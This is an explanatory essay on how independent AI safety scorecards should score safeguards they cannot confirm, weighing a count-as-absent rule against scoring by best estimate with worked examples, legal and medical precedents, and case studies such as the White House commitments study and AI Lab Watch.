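# How AI safety scorecards should treat safeguards they cannot confirm

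## What safety scorecards check and why some safeguards cannot be confirmed

An AI safety scorecard is a published rating of AI products, or of the companies that build them, by an organisation other than the developer. Evaluators list what a responsible product or company should have, look for evidence of each item, and turn their findings into a grade, a number or a warning label. Some scorecards cover consumer chatbots. Others cover AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user by running code, operating a browser or sending messages. A few, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grade developers as a whole. Many of the listed items are safeguards, which are technical measures or procedures meant to stop a product causing harm. Evaluators often cannot find out whether a particular safeguard exists, but they still have to record a result for it.

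Parents and teachers are the main readers of some AI safety ratings, including those from Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families (*How we conduct AI risk assessments*). Business buyers read others, such as RiskRubric, from the industry body the Cloud Security Alliance. RiskRubric gives AI models a score from 0 to 100 and a letter grade, and Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, describes the grades as useful in procurement, deployment and governance decisions. The app maker Skolon is adding ratings from KORA, a child-safety benchmark, beside the AI models that its users can pick. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also include policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need a reliable way to check that promised safeguards exist. US state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and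 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

Some third-party raters have ties to the industry. The Common Sense Media institute that rates AI products takes money from some of the companies whose products it rates, though it keeps full editorial control. Adversa AI, which publishes a rating of AI agents, is a security vendor.

### Checklists and behavioural tests

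Evaluators examine a product in two main ways. They can use an architectural checklist, which lists the safeguards a product should have built in, and score each safeguard by whether it is present. They can also run a behavioural test to see what the product does in use, whatever safeguards its developer claims.

A checklist for a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or partner, would normally include crisis detection, age checks and parental controls. Crisis detection identifies messages about suicide or self-harm and changes the chatbot's response. Age checks range from asking for a date of birth to verifying identity, and parental controls let an adult limit or supervise a child's use. Products differ a good deal on these safeguards. Ryan Brewster and colleagues examined 25 consumer chatbots and found age verification in nine, according to HealthDay's *Companion chatbots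 have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots*. Every general assistant in their sample had a content policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the 15 companion platforms.

Scorecards check different safeguards for an AI agent, because an agent can do damage directly. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach. An approval requirement makes the agent ask before it takes irreversible actions, such as making payments or deleting files. An emergency stop lets the user halt the agent partway through a task, and logs record what it did so that someone can reconstruct events afterwards. Documentation of these safeguards is patchy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) found documentation of sandboxing for nine of 30 agents and of a pause or stop control for 20.

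Scoring even a yes-or-no item requires some decisions. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* gives an agent's approval system up to three points, but only one if the user can switch it off in a single step, for instance with an "always allow" button. It counts only default settings, so a sandbox that the customer has to turn on earns nothing.

A behavioural test avoids these problems because the tester needs to know only how the product responds, not what is inside it. KORA tests each app's behaviour and also reviews its visible design. In the behavioural half, an AI model plays a child and holds 104 conversations with each app, four for each of 26 risks, and a second model grades each conversation 0, 1 or 2. In the design half, evaluators go through 22 checks of features such as the sign-up process, account settings and privacy policy, and compare a minor's account with an adult's. KORA then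 combines the two halves into one score out of 100.

A checklist and a behavioural test can disagree about the same safeguard. A checklist would record that Wysa, a mental-health app, had a pathway for suicidal users, but Seattle's Child reported that testers posing as teenagers could leave it after a single denial. Good behaviour in a test also does not always show whether a safeguard exists. A chatbot that answers a suicidal message with a hotline number may have a dedicated crisis detector, or it may just have learned to respond that way in training. An agent that deletes nothing during a test may have an approval gate, or it may never have tried to delete anything. Some checklist items can therefore stay blank even after testing.

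### Five possible findings

For each item on a checklist, the evaluator reaches one of five findings. A safeguard is confirmed present when the evaluator has good enough evidence that it exists, and confirmed absent when the evidence shows that it does not. An unverified claim is a safeguard that the developer says exists but that no outsider has checked. Silence means that the evaluator could find no statement from the developer about the safeguard. An item is not applicable when the product has no use for the safeguard. Unverified claims and silence both count as "unconfirmed".

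Mozilla Foundation's *Happy Valentine's Day! Romantic AI Chatbots Don't Have Your Privacy at Heart*, a February 2024 review of 11 romantic chatbots, reports both confirmed absences and silence. About 45% of the apps accepted weak passwords, including "1", which is a confirmed absence that anyone can check by signing up. But 73% had published nothing on how they manage security vulnerabilities, and 64% had published nothing clear about encryption, which is silence. The headline figure was that 90% of the apps failed Mozilla's minimum security standards. The researchers wrote that most of the time they could not tell whether an app did the minimum.

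Unverified claims are harder to spot because they look like evidence. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot, a business software company, reports that an outside firm tested the security of its Breeze agents by trying to break into them, but gives no method or results.

Scorecards should distinguish "not applicable" from "unconfirmed." An item is not applicable when the evaluator knows that it doesn't apply to the product. In Mozilla's buyer's guide to connected products, for example, a device that relies on a secure Bluetooth connection and has no password gets "NA" in the password field. The product should not lose points for such an item, so a ten-item checklist becomes a nine-item one for that product. When an item is unconfirmed, the evaluator lacks information about a safeguard that may matter a great deal.

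An evaluator's finding depends partly on where the safeguard is. Evaluators can open the settings menu to see whether a product has parental controls. But crisis detection may run on the developer's servers, where evaluators can't see it, and the sandbox around a closed-source agent is not much easier to inspect. For these safeguards, the developer's own statements may be the only direct evidence.

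### Why the evidence is missing

Developers hold back some details for good reason, since a precise account of how a filter works would help people get past it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical, biological and nuclear threats on these grounds, and expect them to withhold more as misuse grows. They also consider much commercial secrecy legitimate, and think that using expert auditors under confidentiality agreements could deal with it better than publication.

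Companies have no such excuse for other gaps. One of the romantic chatbots in Mozilla's review did not have a proper website. Companies that do publish information are often vague, and some publish a single privacy policy for all their products. According to Mozilla Foundation's *About our Methodology*, researchers often cannot verify which statements in such a policy are true of a particular product.

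Products also change faster than their ratings. A developer can swap the underlying model, rewrite its instructions or change a default without telling anyone. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, and KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* describes each score as a snapshot from the day of the test. So a safeguard that an evaluator confirmed in spring may no longer count as confirmed by autumn.

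Most evaluators work outside the developer, using public documents and the product that any customer can use. When a developer gives an outside assessor more access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can also influence the timing and scope of the assessment and whether the results are published. Evaluators can ask developers for information. Common Sense Media formally requests it before testing and goes ahead whether or not the company answers.

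None of these explanations requires the safeguard to be missing, and none of them rules that out.

### Burden and standard of evidence

Two decisions determine how a scorecard treats an item with limited evidence, and arguments about scorecards tend to confuse them. The burden of evidence determines who must supply the evidence, and so who loses the point if none is supplied. The standard of evidence determines how strong the evidence must be before a safeguard counts as confirmed.

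Mozilla's buyer's guide puts the burden of proof on the company but does not require strong evidence. Its researchers email each company at least three times, starting at least 30 days before publication, to ask how the product meets five minimum security criteria. The product fails if the company's replies and the researchers' own research leave any of the five unanswered. However, Mozilla relies on public documents and companies' answers, does no laboratory testing, and concedes that it often cannot verify whether a company does what it says. A company may well pass by giving a plausible account, but probably will not if it ignores the emails. Another evaluator could do the reverse, requiring code inspection before calling a safeguard confirmed but deducting no points for those that remain unconfirmed.

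Adversa AI uses one scale to set both the standard of evidence and the burden of proof. It gives each of an agent's defences 0 to 3 points and caps the score according to the evidence. Publicly verifiable evidence, such as independent security research or code that anyone can inspect, allows the full 3. Technical documentation from the vendor allows 2, and an inference from the agent's design allows 1. A defence with no evidence scores 0, the same as one the agent is known to lack, which puts the burden on the vendor.

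A scorecard could require much stronger evidence than published documents. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible. A scorecard that required that level of proof today would leave nearly every safeguard unconfirmed.

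### Two products and three scoring rules

Suppose an evaluator has a checklist of ten equally weighted safeguards. For product A, the evaluator confirms that five are present and one is absent, but cannot determine whether the other four are present. For product B, the evaluator confirms that six are present and four are absent.

There are three main rules for scoring A's open items. The count-as-absent rule gives an unconfirmed safeguard the same score as one known to be missing. The best-estimate rule scores the safeguard at the evaluator's probability that it is present. The separate-category rule gives it its own label instead of a single score. Some evaluators instead drop the open items from the count.

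| Treatment of unconfirmed items | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as absent | 5/10 = 50% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Best estimate, with probability *p* | (5 + 4*p*)/10 | 6/10 = 60% |
| Separate category | 5 present, 1 absent, 4 unconfirmed | 6 present, 4 absent |
| Drop from the count | 5/6 = 83% | 6/10 = 60% |

The same two products rank differently depending on how the scorecard treats unconfirmed safeguards. B beats A by ten points if they count as absent, and A beats B by 23 if they are left out. With best estimates, the order depends on *p*, the probability that each of A's four unconfirmed safeguards exists. A leads when 5 + 4*p* is greater than 6, so when *p* is above 0.25. At *p* = 0.5, A scores 70%. If the evaluator judges each safeguard separately, A leads when the four probabilities add up to more than 1. A's true score is between 50%, if all four are missing, and 90%, if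 all four exist.

Giving A half a point for each open item would also bring its score to 70%. Scorecards often award half points, but usually as partial credit for a safeguard that the evaluator judges incomplete or only partly shown. A half-built age check is different from an age check that has a 50% chance of existing, even if both earn half a point.

Dropping the open items is not neutral, because the evaluator in effect assumes that the safeguards nobody could check are present as often as the ones somebody could. A gets the same result as it would with *p* set at 0.83, the rate at which its six settled items were present. Dropping open items would also give B a perfect score if B's developer had concealed that four safeguards were missing, since the evaluator would then count six out of six.

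The scores also depend on the standard of evidence. Suppose two of A's five confirmed safeguards rest on the developer's own documentation, and the evaluator stops accepting such documents as sufficient. A now has three safeguards present, one absent and six unconfirmed, so it scores 30% if unconfirmed items count as absent. If all of B's evidence still meets the standard, A needs *p* to exceed 0.5, twice the earlier figure, to outscore B under the best-estimate rule.

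## The case for counting an unconfirmed safeguard as absent

Under the count-as-absent rule, product A gets no credit for its four unconfirmed safeguards and scores 50%, below product B's 60%. A's developer can correct the score by producing evidence, which is harder for anyone else to do. This supports the rule, even though it may seem harsh to rank A lower when it could have as many as nine safeguards and B has only six.

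An evaluator cannot see a crisis detector that runs on the developer's servers. The developer has the code, the test results and the engineers who built it, and may need only one email to settle whether the detector is in place.

The two kinds of mistake also harm different people. If an evaluator credits an app with a detector it doesn't have, a parent may choose the app for that reason, and a child may come to harm. When the detector is real but gets no credit, the developer loses a point until it supplies the evidence.

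The rule also spares evaluators from guessing. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance that each of A's open safeguards exists at 0.3, and another puts it at 0.7. Using best estimates, the first would give A 62% and the second 78%, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Both would give A 50% if they counted the open safeguards as absent. The rule may also encourage disclosure. Buck Shlegeris points out in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that when assessors use their best guess, a developer doing surprisingly badly is better off keeping quiet.

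### How sure an evaluator should be before giving credit

Suppose an evaluator has to give a safeguard either full credit or none, and let *p* be the probability that the safeguard is present. Say that crediting a missing safeguard does 9 units of harm, and denying credit to one that exists does 1.

The expected loss from giving credit is 9(1 − *p*), because the evaluator loses 9 only if the safeguard is missing. The expected loss from withholding it is *p*. Giving credit is therefore better when 9(1 − *p*) is less than *p*, or when *p* is above 0.9. An evaluator who thinks a safeguard probably exists, with a probability of 0.8, should still withhold credit, because the expected loss is 1.8 from giving it and 0.8 from withholding it.

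If wrongly crediting a safeguard causes a loss of *C* and wrongly denying credit causes a loss of *D*, the threshold probability for giving credit is *C*/(*C* + *D*), which depends only on the ratio of the two losses.

| Cost of a wrong credit : cost of a wrong denial | Give credit only if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 0.25 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 : 1 | 0.75 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.90 |
| 19 : 1 | 0.95 |
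| 99 : 1 | 0.99 |

Choosing the option with the lowest expected cost is a standard way to make decisions under uncertainty. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, applies this principle to software that sorts cases into classes. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's medical version, in which a doctor treats a patient once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a doctor who treats at a 5% risk is in effect judging an untreated case to be 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. Similarly, an evaluator who thought that wrongly crediting a safeguard was 19 times worse than wrongly denying it credit would withhold credit whenever the chance that the safeguard was missing exceeded 5%.

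The 9-to-1 ratio is only an illustration, and the right ratio will vary between safeguards. If a crisis detector is missing, someone could die, so 19 to 1 or even 99 to 1 might be reasonable. For a reminder to take a break from chatting, the two mistakes may be about equally bad, so a probability just over 0.5 would be enough.

A wrong denial can also hurt users. If A has all four of its unconfirmed safeguards, a parent who follows the scores will choose B, with six safeguards, over A, with nine. Evaluators who ignore this harm will set the threshold too high.

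The calculation also doesn't justify a zero for every unconfirmed safeguard. If wrongly giving credit does nine times as much harm as wrongly withholding it, then at a *p* of 0.95, withholding credit has an expected harm of 0.95 and giving it has an expected harm of 0.45. The count-as-absent rule therefore works best when the standard of evidence roughly matches the 90% threshold, so that any safeguard an evaluator is more than 90% sure of already counts as confirmed. The calculation assumes an all-or-nothing score, so it doesn't rule out partial credit.

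### Precedents in law

Courts often decide disputes in which one side holds most of the evidence. They distinguish between the burden of production, the duty to bring forward some evidence on a point, and the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Hosiery Co. v. Express Co.*, a 1922 North Carolina case (reproduced on the case-law site Cetient), the judges had to decide who should prove what a shipment had contained. They put the burden on the plaintiff, who knew the contents. They quoted a treatise on evidence in which Best reasoned that a party with nearly all the evidence could end the dispute at once by producing it, while making the other side prove its case would cause expense and delay.

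Counting an unconfirmed safeguard as absent is an exception to the usual rule about who must prove a claim. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the US Supreme Court began from the default that plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims, according to the extract in JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling* (2005). It put the burden on parents who were challenging a school district's special education plan for their child. The parents argued that the district knew more than they did, but the Court replied that the law already gave them ways to get the evidence. Scorecard evaluators have no such rights, so they have a stronger case for an exception than the parents did. However, an evaluator who publishes that a product lacks a safeguard is making an accusation, and courts normally expect the accuser to prove it.

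The burden of evidence also matters more for scorecards than in court. Driscoll (2005), then the Massachusetts education commissioner, told schools that the *Schaffer* ruling applied only when the evidence was perfectly balanced, which he said was rare. But unconfirmed safeguards are common. Most of the AI agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had no documented sandboxing, so the burden would decide most of the scores on that item.

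Courts sometimes go further and draw an adverse inference, concluding that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. In the D.C. Circuit's *International Union (UAW) v. National Labor Relations Board* (1972), the helicopter maker Gyrodyne had dismissed about 30 union members during an organising campaign and said it was cutting costs. Its hiring records would have shown whether it had replaced them. Gyrodyne refused to hand over the records even under subpoena, and the court ordered the labour board to draw the inference against the company. Judge Skelly Wright traced the rule to 1722 and reasoned that parties normally volunteer their best evidence, so the inference does not depend on a subpoena.

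He also noted that the inference has limits, since the party may have an innocent explanation, or may see no need to respond because the other side has proved so little. NCLC's *Sample Jury Instruction Regarding Missing Evidence* (2019) lets jurors draw the inference only if the party controlled the evidence, could have produced it with reasonable diligence, and had better access to it than the other side. A legal duty to keep records strengthens the inference. Inside Government Contracts' *The Perils of Bad Recordkeeping* (2017) describes the case of Capitol Supply, a government supplier that overwrote its country-of-origin records for years. A federal court inferred from this that Capitol had broken trade rules, partly because regulations and its contracts required it to keep the records. AI developers rarely have a similar duty to keep records for a private scorecard.

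Under the count-as-absent rule, an evaluator can give an unconfirmed safeguard a zero without drawing an adverse inference that it is missing. Similarly, a party in court that fails to meet its burden of production loses the point because it hasn't shown the fact, and the court need not find that the fact is false.

### Precedents in medicine and engineering

In the United States, a drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and the Food and Drug Administration can refuse approval without showing that it is dangerous. eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA*, the federal regulation on new drug applications, lists grounds for refusal that include test results showing a drug is unsafe, results that fail to show it is safe, too little information to tell, and a company's refusal to allow an inspection. Under the statute behind the regulation, which the court quotes in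 OpenJurist's *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*, an official with insufficient information "shall issue an order refusing" approval.

Thalidomide is the best-known example. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official reviewing it, did not trust the manufacturer's safety data and asked for more, according to Global Health NOW. She could withhold approval without knowing that the drug caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application after this became clear. In 1962 Congress extended the same burden to effectiveness, requiring manufacturers to prove that a drug works before they market it, according to the FDA's history of the law.

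Scorecard evaluators can be stricter than the FDA because a zero on a scorecard takes nothing off the market, whereas refusing a good drug can leave sick people without treatment. The federal regulation makes separate provision for drugs that treat life-threatening illnesses, for which a wrong refusal does more harm. But most evaluators, unlike the FDA, cannot read a company's unpublished data, so they will refuse credit to more products that deserve it.

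Engineers in high-risk industries use safety cases, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines as structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain adopted them for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform explosion in 1988. *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* (Hudson, 1994) explains that the rules made operators responsible for producing a safety case for each installation, and that operating an installation without an approved case would be an offence after November 1995. Operators can bring in independent experts to check equipment, but under *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, operators remain responsible for running an effective checking scheme.

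The loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 shows the danger of assuming a system is safe without evidence. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case that left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the summary of the official review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. Many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

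Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, recalled that the Nimrod exercise had produced a large amount of paperwork describing the aircraft as safe when it was not, and he blamed a culture of "paper safety". A scorecard that puts the burden of proof on developers but accepts any plausible document could have the same result.

### The White House commitments study

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted unconfirmed safeguards as absent when they assessed 16 AI companies. All 16 had signed eight voluntary commitments to the US government, seven of them in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, securing models against theft and reporting models' capabilities.

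The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its public documents were enough to show that it had done what it promised, and 0 if the researchers found no evidence or too little. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they searched the company's documents and ran a query through Perplexity, an AI search service. Two researchers scored each pair independently, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

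The mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, or four. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. They averaged 17% in this area, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The area's three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. No company that the researchers assessed on these indicators met more than two.

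The 17% average depends on how Palantir, a data-analysis company, is scored. In the abstract, it is one of the 11 zeros. In the detailed scores, it gets full marks by default because the researchers did not consider it a developer of leading models, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten zeros. A scorecard should leave out companies to which an item doesn't apply, and leaving out Palantir gives 18%. Similar defaults inflate the scores for watermarking, which marks audio and images as AI-generated. The average there was 92%, but half of the companies got the points automatically because they made no audio or image models. The overall mean of 53% therefore combines a strict rule for missing evidence with a generous one for items that don't apply.

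Wang and colleagues thought it fair to judge the companies on public evidence because the companies had made high-profile promises and spoken in favour of transparency. Relying on companies' own disclosures also gave them control over their scores. The researchers chose yes-or-no indicators to make scoring simpler and less subjective, though they acknowledged that this loses information.

They also admitted that companies may have kept their promises without showing it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, involved publishing anything. Some companies may have kept quiet about their security to protect it, and others may not have been free to reveal what they had shared with governments or other companies. So the 17% measures how much the companies had disclosed about protecting their weights, and some of the 11 that scored zero may protect them well.

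A zero could also hide differences between companies. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises, in which staff try to make a system misbehave. It got no point for them because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Palantir also got zero, but the researchers found no evidence that it had done any internal red-teaming.

However, the researchers often took a company's word. OpenAI earned the point for limiting access to weights by describing an internal system that manages permissions. Meta earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with two child-protection organisations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected. The study put a heavy burden on companies to provide evidence but did not set a high standard for it, and a company could gain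 points by documenting its work better.

The study also tests the claim that two evaluators will reach the same score under this rule. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%. If each had awarded points at random at the final rate of 53%, they would still have agreed about half the time. Under the rule, they didn't have to guess whether a company did something in private, but they still had to judge whether a document was good enough. The researchers attributed the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents. Scorers should agree more often if a scorecard's items are more precise.

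### Objections to the rule

Some safeguards work less well once attackers know about them, and a developer that keeps them secret for that reason will lose points. Wang and colleagues accept that a company could undermine the protection of its weights by disclosing everything about it. But they note that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose more without added risk. Anthropic, for instance, got credit for a policy that mentions an insider-risk programme.

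That answer works for a safeguard's existence but less well for its quality, because a statement vague enough to publish safely proves very little. An auditor who can see confidential evidence could help. Without one, a strict scorecard risks losing the trust of people with inside knowledge. Shlegeris reports that this happened when the ratings site AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security.

Small developers may also lose points because they have fewer people to write documents. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Size can't be the whole explanation, since those ten included Apple, IBM and Nvidia. The forum had also published technical guidance, partly to help companies meet such commitments.

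Evaluators can lighten the burden by checking visible safeguards, such as parental controls, themselves and sending developers a short form about the rest. Anthropic already has a web page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done, and a small company could write something similar. This reply gets weaker as the standard of evidence rises. If a scorecard accepts only independent testing, a start-up may be unable to afford proof of a safeguard it has.

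Readers may also take a zero to mean that the product has no such safeguard. Even researchers can make this mistake. The abstract of the White House study describes "systemically poor performance" on weight security, although the researchers measured only what companies made public. A parent glancing at a chatbot's grade is even less likely to distinguish an unconfirmed safeguard from a missing one.

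Evaluators can largely fix this by labelling such items "not demonstrated" and keeping "absent" for safeguards they know are missing. Both would still score zero, just as the FDA can refuse a drug either because it is unsafe or because nobody has shown that it is safe. The headline needs the same wording, since many readers will never open the list of items. "Five of ten safeguards demonstrated" is true of product A whether it has five safeguards or nine. A parent choosing between A and B would still not know which probably has more safeguards.

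## The case for scoring by best estimate

A parent choosing between products A and B wants to know which one probably has more safeguards. The best-estimate rule is meant to show this by scoring each unconfirmed safeguard at its probability of existing. If each unconfirmed safeguard has an even chance of existing, A scores 70% and B scores 60%.

The main argument for scoring by best estimate is that people read a rating as a statement about risk. An evaluator who thinks a crisis detector probably exists but scores it zero therefore misstates their own view of the risk.

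### How readers take a rating

Press coverage of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* shows how quickly people turn grades into claims about safety. The institute's reviewers grade developers partly on what the developers publish, including safety plans and whistleblowing policies. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) called the result a "safety ranking". Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, took Anthropic's top grade, a C+, to mean that it was "the safest AI company in the world". Even the institute wrote that the French developer Mistral "scored dead last on safety", although its reviewers had found little about Mistral to evaluate on some topics.

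If readers will treat the score as an estimate, there is a good case for making it as accurate as possible. Let *p* be the probability that a safeguard is present and *s* the score the evaluator gives it. The score is off by 1 − *s* if the safeguard exists and by *s* if it does not. Under squared error, a common way to judge probability forecasts, the expected error is *p*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *p*)*s*², which simplifies to (*s* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on *s*, and it is zero when *s* equals *p*, so that score minimizes the expected error. At *p* = 0.6, the expected squared error is 0.6 for a score of zero and 0.24 for a score of 0.6.

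Best estimates also let readers decide how cautious to be. A school choosing a chatbot for 12-year-olds might rely only on safeguards whose probability of being in place is above 0.9, while an adult looking for a writing assistant might accept 0.5. If the evaluator publishes a probability of 0.8 for a safeguard, the school can ignore it and the adult can rely on it. If the evaluator scores it as zero instead, both will ignore it. Readers can make this choice only if the evaluator publishes the probability for each safeguard, because many combinations could produce the same total of 70%.

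### Shlegeris's dilemma

In a 2026 post on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood described the trade-off as "incentive compatibility vs calibration". A scoring rule is incentive-compatible if developers do best by being open. Ratings are calibrated if they match the facts on average, so that about 70% of the safeguards rated 0.7 exist.

Scoring by best estimate gives developers with unusually poor safeguards a reason to hide them. Suppose a developer hasn't disclosed whether it has a crisis detector, and an evaluator puts the probability that it does at 0.6 and awards 0.6 of a point. A developer without a detector would lose that 0.6 by admitting it. A developer with one could prove it and get the full point, but would gain only 0.4, compared with a whole point if unconfirmed safeguards started at zero. The evaluator can lower the estimate because the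 developer kept quiet, but unless the estimate falls to zero, a developer without a detector still scores higher by staying silent.

Punishing silence fixes this problem but makes the ratings less believable to outsiders, because a low score may only mean that the developer disclosed little. It also gives the developer an easy reply, which Shlegeris imagines as "that org has no idea what's going on". He expects this reply to work best on the developer's employees and others with private information, who can see that the score is too low. Those employees are also best placed to push for better safeguards from inside.

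Shlegeris does not favor scoring by best estimate. He thinks it may be hard to win support for assessments that assume the worst, but that it may be possible and is plausibly worth trying. Much depends on the evaluator's aim. A rule that rewards hiding information is a serious defect in a scorecard meant to put pressure on developers, but an inaccurate score is worse if the scorecard is meant to help a parent or a business choose a product today.

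### Google's security score

Shlegeris's example is AI Lab Watch, a website where Zach Stein-Perlman rated leading AI developers on their preparations for extreme risks. The site at first rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little about it. Some staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, then said they found the site less credible or usable.

Stein-Perlman seems to have had doubts about the score too. When he announced the project in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, a commenter objected that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic and far more experience of protecting assets. Stein-Perlman replied that he had the same impression, but that it was hard to capture the quality of a company's security with objective criteria based on public information, and he asked for suggestions. So the score left out something he believed, which a best estimate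 would have included.

But that estimate would have rested on thin evidence. The evidence in the thread was Google's general reputation and a comment that it used physical login keys more reliably than some other companies. The Google DeepMind staff knew more, but they stood to benefit from a better rating, and Shlegeris does not say whether they were right about Google's security. The episode is good evidence that a strict score can reduce an evaluator's credibility with insiders, but it does little to show that the score was wrong.

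Stein-Perlman later rebuilt the scorecard, and the security category in the July 2025 version of AI Lab Watch (2025) covered preparations to protect models against the world's most capable hacking organisations. Google DeepMind scored highest in that category with 5%, Anthropic scored 3%, and the other five companies scored zero. Overall, Anthropic led with 27% and Google DeepMind had 21%. Security made up 12% of the overall score, so raising Google DeepMind's security score to 50% would have lifted its total to about 26%. An evaluator's guess about one largely hidden area could therefore have nearly eliminated Anthropic's lead.

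### What the percentages meant

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard site as a collection of information. When a commenter, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, asked why it then had so many numbers, Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing and conveyed real information that a more conservative design would lose. Another commenter, who had helped design the site, said the numbers showed readers where the interesting differences were.

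Anders Lindström, a third commenter, called it silly to give a score "based on guesswork" and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. The question was fair, because a score of 37% could reflect how much a company had done, how much that mattered, how sure Stein-Perlman was, or some mixture of these. On the site, he called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers.

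An evaluator who follows the best-estimate rule can give Lindström a clearer answer. On a yes-or-no item, 0.37 means the evaluator expects about 37 of every 100 safeguards with that score to exist. The number still involves judgement, but later evidence can show whether that judgement was sound. Scores for how well a safeguard works are harder to defend this way, because there may never be a clear yes-or-no answer to check them against.

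Stein-Perlman also gave a broader reason to care about accuracy. In the forum discussion *Akash's Shortform*, he asked people to think of work like his as "evaluation" more than "criticism", and wrote that evaluation often needs to be "quite truth-tracking". A critic can reasonably attack a company for keeping its security secret, but an evaluator who scores the security itself has to judge how good it is.

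### How to make an estimate

An evaluator can start with the share of comparable products that have the safeguard. For age verification, that share was 36% among the chatbots Brewster and colleagues examined. The choice of comparison group can matter more than any later step in the estimate. For a self-harm policy, an app that is part companion and part assistant could start at 47% if compared with the companion platforms in that sample, or close to 100% if compared with the general assistants.

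Rates based on documents may understate how common a safeguard is. Some of the agents with no documented sandboxing in the AI Agent Index, for example, may have had sandboxes that nobody wrote about. The best comparison would be with products that were once equally opaque and whose safeguards later became known, but few evaluators know of many such products.

The evaluator then adjusts the starting rate for what is known about the particular developer. A specific claim should raise it more than a vague one, because a company without a crisis detector is less likely to describe what triggers one and which hotline it displays. A record of false claims should lower it. Leaks, lawsuits and outside research can raise or lower it substantially. For example, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* describes a Google DeepMind report with almost no information about its safeguards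 against biological misuse. The company used classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous outputs, but did not mention them in the report. An evaluator who applied the count-as-absent rule to the report alone would have given that safeguard a zero.

Odds make these adjustments easier to calculate. The evaluator converts the starting rate to odds, then multiplies by how many times as likely the evidence is if the safeguard exists as if it doesn't. A starting rate of 0.5 gives odds of 1 to 1. If the developer's detailed description is four times as likely to come from a company that has the detector as from one that doesn't, the odds become 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8.

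Suppose product A is a companion chatbot. The figures here are invented, but they show how an evaluator might score its four unconfirmed safeguards.

| Safeguard | Starting rate | Evidence about A | Odds multiplied by | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis detector | 0.50 | Detailed description from the developer | 4 | 0.80 |
| Age estimation from chats | 0.20 | Nothing found | 1 | 0.20 |
| Human review of flagged chats | 0.40 | An earlier claim about a similar feature was false | ½ | 0.25 |
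| Safety tests before each update | 0.50 | A leaked work schedule includes them | 3 | 0.75 |

The four estimates add up to 2, so A scores 7 out of 10, or 70%. The multiplier of 1 for age estimation assumes that the developer's silence is not evidence either way, which may be too generous.

The evaluator can also tell the parent how likely A is to beat B. A has more safeguards than B if at least two of the four exist. If the four are independent, the chance of that is about 74%, with a 23% chance of a tie and a 3% chance that A has fewer. But a developer that skipped one safeguard may well have skipped others, so the chance that all four are missing, which would leave A with fewer than B, is probably higher than 3%.

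Evaluators will disagree about the inputs but may still agree on the ranking. If one evaluator puts the chance of each open safeguard at 0.3 and another puts it at 0.7, their scores for A would differ by 16 points, but both would rank A ahead of B.
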